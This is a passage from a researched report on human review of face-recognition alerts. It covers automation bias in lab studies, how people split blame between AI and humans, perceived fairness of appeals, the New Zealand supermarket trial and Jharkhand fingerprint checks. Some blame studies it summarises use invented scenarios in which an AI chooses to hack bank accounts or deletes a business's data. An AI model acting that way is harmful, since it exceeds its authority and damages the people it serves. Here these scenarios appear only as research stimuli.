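A shop that has staff check alerts relies on the staff to catch the remaining errors. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, simulated the work of an officer who supervises passport gates. Thirty students judged 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed different people. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". 60% of the labels were right, 20% wrong and 20% unresolved.

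The researchers told the students to ignore the labels, but the students could not entirely do so. They judged 81% of matches and 69% of mismatches correctly when the label was right, and 72% and 61% when it was wrong. Another 30 students then received instructions closer to a real reviewer's. They learned that most labels were right but some were wrong, so they should check each pair carefully. The labels affected this group more:

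| Label | Correct answers when the faces matched | Correct answers when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 85% | 70% |
| Unresolved | 74% | 69% |
| Wrong | 66% | 48% |

When two different people's faces were labelled a match, as in a false alert in a shop, the students spotted the mismatch 48% of the time, compared with 69% when they saw no label.

A final group of 30 students saw no wrong labels during the first two-thirds of the task, and early feedback encouraged them to trust the labels. In the final third, their accuracy on mismatches was 39 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones. That figure is uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch in that part of the task. The students in the table saw only three each. The researchers also made up the labels, which were wrong much more often than current software is.

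Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the same idea on a larger and more varied group and asked whether the source of the answer mattered. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who misjudged pictures of celebrities. The rest rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different to certainly the same. One group believed a computer had already judged each pair, another believed a person had, and a control group received no prior answer.

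The control group mistook two different people for the same person in 19% of cases. The other volunteers did so in 25% of cases after a prior answer of "same" and 17% after "different". The gap was almost identical whether the answer supposedly came from a computer (8.7 points) or a person (8.3 points), although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18% of those asked about people) than distrusted computers' ability (8% of those asked about computers).

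Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. Another possibility is that a label changes how much resemblance people require before they answer "same". Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates the two. Let H be the share of true pairs that people call the same, and F the share of mismatched pairs that they call the same. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

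sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that people tell matches from mismatches better, and a higher c means that they require more resemblance. After the answer "same", H was 72% and F was 25%, which gave a d′ of 1.24 and a c of 0.05. After "different", H was 66% and F was 17%, which gave a d′ of 1.38 and a c of 0.27. The difference in d′ was within the margin of error, but c clearly changed. The volunteers told faces apart about equally well after either answer, but accepted a weaker resemblance after "same". Near the middle of the scale, the effect was as large as the step from "not sure" to "somewhat certain", although ratings moved by only 0.39 of a step on average.

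If Howard and colleagues are right, telling staff to look harder will not remove the bias. Their result also casts doubt on checks that involve no software. When a colleague points at a customer and says "That's him", a guard receives the same kind of prior answer. So does the second employee in a two-person check who has heard the first one's opinion.

A reviewer who has seen the software's answer therefore does not give an independent second opinion, even if the law requires a person to check each match. A test by Phillips and colleagues shows the value of independence. Examiners and software gave their ratings without access to each other's answers, and averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings.

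Such independence is difficult to arrange at a shop door, because staff see a pair of pictures only when the software has reported a match, so the alert amounts to a label reading "same". A shop could mix in some pairs that it knows to be mismatches, which would give staff a reason to doubt the alerts and let the shop measure how many false matches each of them misses. When a customer complains the next day, the shop can get an independent judgement more easily, by sending both pictures to somebody who does not know what the software or the guard decided.

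### Rare mismatches and limited time

Most experiments use equal numbers of matching and mismatched pairs of faces, but impostors are rare at a passport desk. Mueller and colleagues report Papesh and Goldinger's finding that people missed a quarter of mismatches when these made up 50% of the pairs, and nearly half when they made up 10%.

Whether this affects a shop depends on how many of its alerts are false. In the invented example, a third of alerts were wrong at the middle threshold and 7% at the high one. Raising the threshold would give staff fewer false alerts, but they would be more likely to miss each one. Innocent customers would still be better off. If staff missed a quarter of 5 false alerts a day, 1.25 would get through, compared with 0.25 if they missed half of 0.5.

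Mueller and colleagues tested whether software helps people find rare mismatches. They showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of faces, including 16 mismatches. Participants judged each pair unaided, then again after seeing a real algorithm's answer, which was right every time. They knew the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate in similar tests. In a pilot, 30 people had averaged 64% on these pairs. The algorithm's help made the Londoners more accurate, but none reached the 100% they would have scored by copying its answers.

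About half the participants saw the algorithm's similarity score and the rest saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by similar amounts, but those who saw only the verdict leaned further towards "match" and so missed more mismatches. The verdict also changed their confidence as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones, while people who saw the scores were more cautious near the threshold. This is a reason to show staff the score, despite the National Academies' warning that operators misread scores. The researchers had rescaled the score so that the threshold fell at 0.5, and had explained what it meant.

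It is less certain that the bare verdict caused the lean towards "match". Another 111 people, who knew nothing of any software, leaned that way about as much. The scarcity of mismatches may produce the tendency by itself, and the scores may reduce it.

Reviewers may also have to hurry. Hua and colleagues showed participants each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked for a first answer. They then showed the software's answer, without showing the faces again, and asked for a final answer. To give participants some mistakes to correct, the researchers reversed the software's answer on six of the 78 pairs, choosing pairs near its threshold. This reduced its accuracy to 92.3%, a figure the participants knew.

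| Viewing time | People alone | People with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 92.3% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 92.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 92.3% |
| All | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

(The separate figures for people alone at each viewing time follow from the published averages.)

Software helped most when participants had the least time. Participants who followed the software corrected a wrong first answer 1,513 times and abandoned a right one 138 times. Those 138 cases matter most for recourse, because a reviewer is there to catch such software errors. On the pairs that the software got wrong, seeing its answer reduced the number of correct responses by 31% at ten seconds and by about 45% at the shorter viewing times. There were only two such pairs for each viewing time, so this difference may be due to chance. Participants who had been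 guessing switched to the software's wrong answer on 33% of these pairs, while those who had been definite switched on 7%. An earlier version of the experiment with an easier test produced the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant.

People with software do worse than software alone, so removing reviewers may be sensible where they can overrule the software in either direction, as at a passport gate. In a shop, staff review only the matches the software reports, so they can cancel an alert but not create one. A poor reviewer lets in some people on the watchlist, but innocent customers are still safer with that reviewer than with none.

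### How many false alerts survive review

The following calculation is illustrative. The software in the invented shop produces 5 false alerts a day. If the reviewer catches 90% of them,

5 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.5

survive each day, or about 183 a year. If deference to the software lowers the catch rate to 60%,

5 × (1 − 0.60) = 2

survive each day, or 730 a year. The software is no worse than before, but guards act on four times as many false alerts.

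A fall of 30 percentage points is larger than the experiments found when they compared a wrong "same" with no answer at all. They also started from lower catch rates:

| | Caught with no prior answer | Caught after a wrong "same" | Surviving a day with no prior answer | Surviving a day after a wrong "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reviewer | 90% | 60% | 0.5 | 2 |
| Howard and colleagues | 81% | 75% | 0.95 | 1.25 |
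| Fysh and Bindemann, careful checking | 69% | 48% | 1.55 | 2.6 |

Adding a second employee may help less than a shop expects. Suppose both must confirm an alert and each independently catches 90% of the false ones. Of five false alerts a day, 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.05 would get past both, or about 18 a year. If the second employee hears the first one's verdict and so catches only 60%, 5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.2 a day would get past both, or 73 a year.

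Two employees who never confer can still make the same mistakes, because some faces are harder to match than others. Suppose every reviewer catches four of the day's five false alerts but has an even chance of missing the fifth, which involves a very close lookalike. The average catch rate is still 90%, but an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 false alerts a day now get past both reviewers, all involving the lookalike. That is five times as many as with independent errors. Something like this probably happens in practice, since Carragher and Hancock found that people and software tend to err on the same pairs.

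### What the laboratory leaves out

The students and paid volunteers in these experiments had little at stake, since their answers had no effect on real shops or customers. Real consequences might make shop staff more careful. They could also make staff more willing to accept a match, if they are more afraid of missing a violent offender than of having to apologize to a customer.

Fatigue is likely to make reviewers less accurate at work than in these tests. Several of the tests took less than half an hour, whereas a shift lasts all day. Fysh and Bindemann cite studies in which people missed more mismatches as a long session went on. They also note that one officer may supervise up to seven passport gates at once.

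Other omissions probably make human reviewers look worse than they are. Participants judged strangers, but people are extremely accurate with faces they know, so an employee may see at once that an alert about a regular customer is wrong. The participants also could not question anyone. Even in Sydney, where the applicants stood at the desk, the officers had only a face and a photograph to compare. A guard can ask for a name, listen to an explanation and read a passport, although a guard who believes the software is never wrong may suspect that the passport is fake. A guard has to stop the customer to have this conversation, and none of these experiments measured how many false alerts it would clear up.

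## Experiments on whom people blame and which appeals they find fair

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone predicts that people will blame a guard who stops the wrong customer after a false alert. Psychologists test such predictions with vignettes, short invented stories in which they change a single detail, such as whether a person or a program made the decision. Vignettes are good at showing whether that detail matters, but they measure attitudes. Participants never have to pay damages or decide whether an appeal is worth the trouble.

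### The same decision by a person and by a machine

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about 400 Americans to judge bail decisions in Florida. Each participant read the cases of eight defendants, drawn from real records, four handled by a human judge and four by an AI program. Half the participants read that the judge or program only gave advice, and half that it made the decision. After learning whether each defendant later reoffended, participants rated several statements, including one that the program should take the blame.

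Participants blamed human judges and programs about equally, and not very much. They gave human judges more responsibility for the job itself, agreeing more strongly that a judge had the task, the authority and the skills, and an obligation to see the work done properly. After a mistake, however, they demanded barely more of humans than of programs. For both, they agreed most strongly that the decision-maker should justify the decision. Agreement with this statement was slightly higher for human advisers than for AI advisers (by 0.17 on a seven-point scale), with no clear difference between human and AI decision-makers. Ratings of the duty to compensate victims did not differ between humans and AI.

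The result on compensation is odd because a program has no money. Ratings for both were low, and Lima and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected the court, the government or nobody to pay. The survey did not ask about these bodies or the program's developer, so it cannot show whom participants would have blamed if given more options.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found a large difference between the blame assigned to people and to machines. Volunteers from Britain and the United States read stories about money stolen from hacked bank accounts. In some stories a person instructed an AI, and in others the AI instructed the person. Participants scored each party's blame from 0 to 100, and the scores did not have to add up to 100.

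| What the party did | Blame if a person did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the order to hack | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked on the other's order | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack when asked for money | 94 | 74 |

The person received more blame than the AI for the same act in every row, although the two columns come from different groups of participants. In the story most like a false alert, an AI tells a person what to do and the person does it. The person scored 87 and the AI 57, as the crumple zone would predict. The comparison with a false alert is loose, because a hacker knows that hacking is a crime, whereas a guard believes the customer is a thief. Intent may also explain the contrast with the bail study. Readers probably find criminal intent easier to imagine in a person than in a program, while a bail decision can turn out badly without anyone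 having meant harm.

People sometimes blame the machine more than the human in the same story. When a person asked only for money and the AI chose to get it by hacking, the AI scored 74 for blame and the person 50.

Studies of cars also conflict, and Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that the direction of the difference depends on the comparison. Awad and colleagues (2020) described cars driven jointly by a person and a computer, and found that people blamed the computer less when both made a mistake. Franklin and colleagues (2021) compared automated cars with human drivers in the same difficult situations, and found that people blamed the automated cars more. This may be because people can blame the person in a shared car, who could have prevented the crash, while an automated car driving alone has no such person. A shop where staff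 check every alert is more like the shared car.

Bigman and colleagues found that people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated against women in hiring than when a person did, because they were less likely to see the algorithm as prejudiced. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people considered an algorithm's risk assessments less fair than human ones, even when both were equally accurate and equally biased. These findings can both be true because outrage depends on what people think the decision-maker's motives were, while a judgement of fairness can be about the method. An employer whose software discriminates could then escape some of the anger that a prejudiced manager would attract, even though the public trusts the software less.

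### Blame for the people behind the machine

In the bail study, participants could blame only one party at a time. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) let 1,153 people in three studies assign blame separately to an AI system, its developer and the organisation using it.

In the hiring study, 209 participants read about Taylor, who applied for a programming job at a technology firm and was rejected by its AI. In different versions, the AI gave no reason, cited her lack of experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. The sexist reason greatly increased blame for the developer, increased it somewhat less for the firm, and did not change it for the AI. Citing lack of experience did not change how much participants blamed any of them, which is evidence against the hope that explanations will lead the public to hold a system's makers responsible.

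The other two studies described a hospital whose AI had classed a patient as non-urgent. After an eight-hour wait, the patient either received some medication or died. The death increased blame most for the hospital, while a discriminatory reason still increased it most for the developer. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. The developer determines how the system reaches its decisions, and the hospital determines where to use it and so how much harm it can do. If the same pattern holds in shops, which these studies did not test, customers would blame the supplier more for racial bias in the matches, and the shop more for an injury that happened while guards were removing someone.

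How much participants blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all. Those who wrote that the machine was at fault blamed it about as much as its developer and user, while those who rejected that idea gave it almost no blame. Participants who blamed the machine also tended to blame the developer slightly more than others did, which was possible because they rated each party on a separate scale.

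Adding parties to a story can reduce the blame for one of them. When Carro and Lagnado described the hacking AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Introducing the AI's developer also lowered the user's blame ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. A shop that can point to several suppliers might likewise receive less blame.

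### Where the machine's share of the fault goes

A court awarding damages must divide a fixed total among the parties, and it cannot assign a share to software, because software is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign the software's share when they have to. Their 199 American participants acted as jurors, each judging two of four invented incidents involving generative AI. In one, criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In the others, a diet plan harmed a man with kidney problems, an author's manuscript leaked after an editor gave it to an AI, and an AI deleted a business's data.

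Participants learned a simplified legal test of fault. It asks whether a party showed a lack of care, whether the harm would have happened without that party, and whether the party could have foreseen it. They then divided the fault three times:

1. Among the victim, the person using the AI, the company providing it, and the AI itself.
2. Among the three others, after learning that an AI cannot bear legal fault.
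3. Among the same three again, after learning the rules that turn fault into money. A calculator on the screen showed what each division would mean in dollars.

In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some of the fault to the AI in at least one accident. They did so in 97 of 389 answers, and more often in the accidents involving the manuscript and the lost data, where the company providing the AI had helped cause the harm.

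Three participants began with the same division for the manuscript: 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. When the AI no longer had a share, one participant gave its 15% to the company. Another increased the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the author, 47% for the company and 41% for the editor. The third reduced the company's share to 30% and raised the author's to 25% and the editor's to 45%.

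Nguyen and colleagues call such movement towards the victim or the user "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. Let a be the AI's original share and d the increase in the company's share. The amount that leaked is then

L = a − d.

For the third participant, this is 15 − (−10) = 25 percentage points. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers, or 73%. It leaked only to the user in 31 answers, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17.

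The other measure counts leakage only when the company receives less than its proportional share. If a party had a share s in the first round, its proportional share in the second is

s × 100 / (100 − a).

The company's share would be 40 × 100/85, or about 47%, so the participant who scaled up everyone's share proportionally shows no leakage. By this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%.

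The 73% figure is more informative if the AI is like an employee, because the company should then take over its whole share, as employers generally do for their staff. If the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, the 27% figure is better, because American courts commonly divide a bankrupt defendant's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their own. Both figures may be too high, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice and no comparison group repeated the task without the change in the rules. The experiment also had no version in which a human employee made the mistake, so it cannot show that blame is lost more easily when a machine errs.

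### Liability cliffs

The participants assigned shares of fault, which the law would convert into an award. Under comparative negligence, a victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $99,000. Under contributory negligence, the same victim recovers nothing. Nguyen and colleagues call such a drop a liability cliff. A milder rule puts the cliff at 50%, so a victim with 49% of the fault recovers $51,000 and one with 50% recovers nothing.

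Other fault thresholds can help the victim. Normally each defendant might owe only its own share, so the victim would recover little if the one mostly at fault has no money. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full award from any defendant who is partly at fault. Some states apply it only to a defendant with most of the fault.

The following amounts are illustrative and based on a loss of $100,000. They result from applying comparative negligence to the three participants' answers about the manuscript, with joint and several liability for any party assigned at least 51% of the fault.

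| What happened to the AI's share | Author | Company | Editor | Award if both defendants can pay | Award if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company took it all | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Fault moved to the author and editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

All three participants originally agreed on the company's fault, yet the author could receive either $90,000 or $30,000. Under contributory negligence, the author would receive nothing in any of these cases.

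Few participants adjusted their percentages to avoid a cliff, as jurors who know about one might do if they think the outcome unjust. Of 258 answers given under a rule with a cliff, 10 moved across the threshold, nine of them in the victim's favour. In a group whose rules had no cliff, 3 of 131 answers did. Together, the rules with cliffs made a division that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but no rule had a clear effect by itself.

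Participants who crossed a threshold did not mention the money. One raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, now assuming that the company had given the editor reason to think the manuscript would be safe. Another cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could apply joint and several liability to careless providers and users of generative AI without tempting jurors to invent fault. The experiment is rather small for that conclusion, since the data are compatible with an increase of up to 15 percentage points under the rule with a 51% threshold. Best and Donohue, whose work they cite, found that real juries were less likely to put most of the fault on the victim in states where doing so would bar any award. Those states may differ in other ways, but real jurors have also seen the injured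 person, which gives them more reason to adjust the percentages. The proposed rule would not help in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim.

### Which appeals people find fair

A customer wrongly turned away by a guard may care more about getting back into the shop than about how fault is divided. The usual proposal is to have a person review the decision. Lyons and colleagues found strong support for human review in the Australian submissions, but few submitters asked whether procedures designed to correct human errors would suit software.

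Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanation, human oversight and the right to appeal together. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose loan application a bank's software had rejected. In half of the story's 24 versions, Kim received an explanation that gave the weight of each factor and the changes that would have secured the loan. The software either worked alone or passed cases to an employee when it was unsure. Kim either could not appeal, could submit new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to decide afresh. The loan was for either a house or a holiday.

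Explanations made participants think the bank had informed Kim more fairly, and either kind of appeal made them think the procedure was fairer. Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect, and it made no difference whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Participants' overall sense of fairness was more closely related to their view of the procedure than to their view of the information.

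Even with an appeal, they did not think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average ratings were:

| | No appeal | New information, same system | New decision by another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim could express a view | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Participants valued an appeal about equally whether or not Kim had received an explanation to use in it, so perceived fairness is a poor guide to whether an appeal works. Stewart's list of failed challenges shows that someone with a right to appeal but no evidence may have little chance of winning. An organisation could therefore seem fairer by offering an appeal that seldom changes a decision. This may not work everywhere, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that none of the appeal designs they tested for social media made decisions seem fairer.

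### Whether people want a human reviewer

Oversight had no effect in the loan experiment, which is surprising because 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement when they explained what would have made the process fairer. Of the others, 47 liked the speed of a process without people and 39 thought that software would remove human bias.

A later experiment from the same university in Delft found that human involvement did affect people's judgments. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a proposed Amsterdam system for detecting illegal holiday lets. Participants thought a person and software together were more capable and better-intentioned than software alone. Those who thought the decision-maker capable and honest also tended to consider the process fair.

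Several differences could explain the change. The bank's employee looked only at cases in which the software was unsure, so participants could not be sure that anyone had looked at Kim's. The later experiment concerned a city enforcing its rules, and residents cannot switch city councils as a borrower can switch banks. Its participants also answered questions about the decision-maker's qualities, which may have drawn their attention to the presence of a person. The way researchers present the options can also matter. Yurrita and colleagues describe a study by Nagtegaal in which participants preferred combining people and software on complex tasks only when each of them saw both options.

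People may want a human reviewer because they hope to persuade one. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposed this explanation and found that people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human reviewers. It would explain why someone might accept software for the original decision but not for the appeal. In a survey for Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, respondents chose an algorithm over a person as the initial decision-maker 52.2% of the time. But a reviewer who can be persuaded can help a guilty customer as well as an innocent one, and the face-matching experiments give little reason to expect a person to notice the software's mistake unaided.

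Interviews suggest that people want more than a person at the end of the process. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who had rented out their homes to imagine that the Amsterdam system had flagged them. They wanted to discuss the evidence with officials and outside advisers, get help from the city and from others in the same position, and know who was responsible for the decision. The city had not put the system into use, so the interviewees were predicting what they would need.

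People who have appealed real decisions report more basic problems. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a platform's decision. Many had trouble finding out how to start an appeal, and some never received an answer. In the loan experiment, participants could assume that Kim knew how to appeal and that the bank would reply.

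## Measurements from entry systems in use

Two large field studies show how face and fingerprint recognition errors affect people. One examined false matches in New Zealand supermarkets that used face recognition to keep banned customers out. The other examined false non-matches in ration shops in the Indian state of Jharkhand that used fingerprints to confirm who could collect subsidised food.

### The supermarket trial

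Foodstuffs North Island ran its trial in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The cameras made 225,972,004 face scans and the software raised 1,742 alerts, or about one for every 130,000 scans. The cameras often scanned the same person several times, so this rate is not the share of shoppers who set off an alert. Stores received an average of about 70 alerts each over the seven months, or one every three days.

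In a supermarket trial of facial recognition, alerts went to a smartphone-sized handheld device, and two trained employees had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. According to interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets*, the device showed extreme close-ups of the face, without hair or clothing, so an employee could confirm a match and still not know which shopper to look for. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended larger images.

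Early figures from Foodstuffs North Island suggest that staff responded to just under half of alerts by asking the person to leave, only watched the person in about a quarter, and did nothing in another quarter. *Facing the future*, by the law firm Simpson Grierson, explains that the company raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial, after two misidentifications. The published totals combine alerts from before and after the change, so they do not give the error rate at either setting.

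### Five, nine, 13 or 117 failures

When the trial ended, Foodstuffs announced one misidentification and four cases in which staff had established a customer's identity by speaking to them. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* objected that all five were cases of mistaken identity. The consumer group also argued that the error rate should be based on the about 875 people staff had approached, which made it one in 175, rather than on the total number of alerts.

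In the final evaluation, Scarlatti, an analytics firm paid by Foodstuffs, raised the number of known mistaken approaches to nine. Staff had asked two of the nine people to leave. About half of the alerts led to an approach, so nine mistakes is roughly one in 97 approaches. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) gives a success rate of over 98% for 1,742 alerts. That figure can only refer to how rarely staff were known to have approached the wrong person, because staff did not confirm 534 of the alerts (31%), and an employee's decision not to act on a match doesn't show that the match was right.

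The larger counts come from the Commissioner's inquiry report. Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, adds up the cases it describes:

| Cases | What the stores' records show |
|---|---|
| Up to 13 | Staff approached someone without two people verifying the match, or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person |
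| 31 | Staff approached someone, but the notes do not record whether the person was a match |
| 73 | The notes leave unclear both whether the person was a match and whether staff approached them |
| 117 | Total |

These numbers count different things, so they do not really conflict. The nine are people staff are known to have mistaken for someone else, and they are presumably among the 13. The other four or so may have been the right people, approached by staff who had skipped the check. Sagen calls all 117 cases potential failures of verification, which is fair, but the figure is not a count of innocent customers. Staff may never have spoken to some of the 73.

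Counting every unclear case as a success would be equally wrong. If all 31 people in the second row were innocent, wrong approaches would rise from nine to 40, or about one in 22. If all 117 were innocent, the rate would be about one in seven. The records are not enough to narrow this range.

Even 117 is not a firm upper limit. A match counts as "confirmed" if two employees agreed with the software, so an innocent customer who left without arguing could be recorded as a confirmed offender. To estimate roughly how many there might be, suppose that all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false matches, and that each employee independently caught 75% of false matches, as the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' laboratory experiment did after a prior answer of "same". One false match in 16 would get past both employees, so 534 rejections would imply about 36 mistaken confirmations. If the second employee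 simply agreed with the first, the number would be 178. Both figures are guesses, since the volunteers saw difficult pairs and some of the 534 alerts may have been correct. But an error count that depends on customers protesting could easily be several times too low.

### What "human error" covers

Scarlatti attributed all nine of the trial's mistakes to failures in the human process. In the best-known case, staff at a Rotorua supermarket told Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman on a birthday outing, that she was banned for shoplifting. The store called it a "genuine case of human error" (Conchie, *Supermarket facial recognition trial*, 2024). Solomon said the staff were looking at a picture of a different woman, who was wearing a cap (Waatea News, *Facial recognition fails tech and ethics tests*, 2024).

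According to Consumer NZ, Solomon showed identification, but the store still removed her. Having staff who could check her identification did not protect her, because they believed the alert despite having the authority and evidence to overrule it.

Employees are partly responsible for such mistakes, since the two-person check exists to catch them. But calling the mistakes human error puts the blame on the employees nearest the customer, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone predicts. Other people had made those employees' job harder by leaving low-quality images on the watchlists, a problem that retraining staff would not fix. The inquiry report, as Sagen quotes it, found that Foodstuffs should have checked for such images before the trial began, and listed this failure among four causes of a serious misidentification.

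RNZ's *Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail* (2024) reported that Solomon took a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. The trial's data cannot settle the wider charge that the system misidentified Māori customers more often, because Foodstuffs, citing privacy, did not record the ethnicity of the people it misidentified. Even with those records, nine known errors would have been too few to compare ethnic groups reliably. The supplier had trained the software on similar groups in Australia but not on New Zealanders, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner said it could not be completely confident that the software was free of bias against Māori and Pacific people. The Office told Foodstuffs to monitor the effect of skin tone in future.

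### The fall in harm, and the comparison that weakened

Scarlatti estimated that face recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%, or about 100 incidents of assault, abuse and disorderly conduct. It attributed around half of the reduction to staff stepping in early and the rest to offenders staying away.

Foodstuffs North Island had planned to compare the trial stores with at least 25 others that had no face recognition. The comparison stores reported incidents less diligently as the trial went on, and the evaluation relied more on changes in outcomes over time. The stores were also not randomly assigned to the two groups.

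Changes over time are hard to interpret because retail crime fluctuates for many reasons. Across all of the co-operative's stores, most of which had no face recognition, recorded incidents fell by 8% in April to June 2024 and rose by nearly 5% in the following quarter. A 16% fall may well be real, but with weak comparison data it is hard to distinguish from swings of this size.

The size of the estimate also makes it unclear what the stores counted as incidents. If 100 incidents were 16% of the total, the 25 stores would otherwise have had about 625. Yet according to Consumer NZ, Foodstuffs had reported only 130 incidents of assault or abuse across its 320 North Island stores in the six months to March 2024. The trial stores probably counted a wider range of behaviour or recorded it more carefully, and they may have had unusually many incidents to begin with. Foodstuffs declined to give Consumer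 NZ the figures that would have explained the difference.

The Commissioner nevertheless accepted that the software had made a clear difference, especially to violence. Interest.co.nz reports that physical violence featured in 12 of 85 incidents in the first half of the trial and 1 of 48 in the second. These numbers are small, and the software was running in both halves, so they don't compare stores with and without it.

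### Staff who worked from memory

The control stores also provided a limited human baseline. Early results suggested that stores with face recognition became "around 40% better" than control stores at recognising people they had banned, according to Foodstuffs North Island. If staff working from memory spotted 10 banned visitors a month, staff with the software would spot about 14. The number of banned people who went unnoticed in either group of stores is unknown, because nobody records a visitor they fail to recognise.

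The figure is even less informative about innocent customers. Comparing the software with a guard's memory would require knowing how often staff in the control stores approached the wrong person, and there is no published count. Scarlatti could offer only its judgement that the software most likely increased the chance of staff approaching someone by mistake, because face recognition led to more approaches.

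Some invented figures show what this judgement assumes. Suppose staff working from memory make 100 approaches and 2% are mistakes, so they stop two innocent people. With software they make 140 approaches. If 2% are still mistakes, the number of innocent people stopped rises to 2.8. The error rate would have to fall to about 1.4% to keep the number at two. This is possible, because a guard who can consult a picture may be more careful than one relying on memory. The trial did not measure the error rate, so it is much stronger evidence that software finds more banned people than it is about which arrangement wrongs fewer innocent ones.

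### Why the Commissioner approved the trial, and why critics disagree

The Commissioner found that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. Scanning every visitor's face was a serious intrusion, but the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. Besides requiring a two-person check and rapid deletion, the trial's rules barred stores from listing children or people they thought vulnerable, and from sharing their watchlists. The ban on sharing matters because one wrong entry on a shared list could have shut someone out of many of the country's supermarkets. Simpson Grierson notes that 95% of New Zealanders visit one of the two big supermarket groups in any given week.

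The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) adds that the results call for "a degree of caution", and the approval covers only the trial as Foodstuffs ran it. Before making the system permanent, the company had to, among other things, review whether the 92.5% threshold was high enough and limit the watchlists to people who had done serious harm.

Sagen argues that the trial was unlawful. The Privacy Act requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to check that information is accurate before using it, but Foodstuffs used poor pictures and kept unclear notes. The trial also failed to show that face recognition was necessary, because without good data from the other stores nobody could tell whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. Sagen also questions the independence of the people judging the trial. Foodstuffs paid the evaluator and supervised the inquiry's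 interviews with store staff, and the Commissioner's office had recommended the trial and advised on its safeguards.

The argument about accuracy is stronger statistically than legally. The 117 doubtful cases show that the official error rate rests on poor records, but they do not by themselves prove a breach, because a duty to take reasonable steps allows for some mistakes. The argument about necessity is harder to dismiss, because no group of stores tried the obvious alternative of hiring more guards, which most people in Foodstuffs' own survey preferred in principle.

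Foodstuffs' two co-operatives have since permanently installed face recognition in 28 supermarkets, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*. New Zealand now has a privacy code for biometric systems.

### Fingerprints at the ration shop

India's Public Distribution System sells subsidised grain to households with ration cards, through local Fair Price Shops. Some of the grain disappears on the way, often because dealers sell it elsewhere. Economists call the loss leakage:

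leakage = value of grain the government supplies − value that households receive.

To reduce it, Jharkhand began to require customers at ration shops to prove their identity with a fingerprint. A machine in the shop compared the print with the one stored under Aadhaar, India's national identity number. The check could turn away a rightful customer if the machine failed to recognise a worn fingerprint, or if the household had never linked its Aadhaar number to its ration card, which left the machine with nothing to compare. In the second case, the family gets no grain even though the matching software has made no error.

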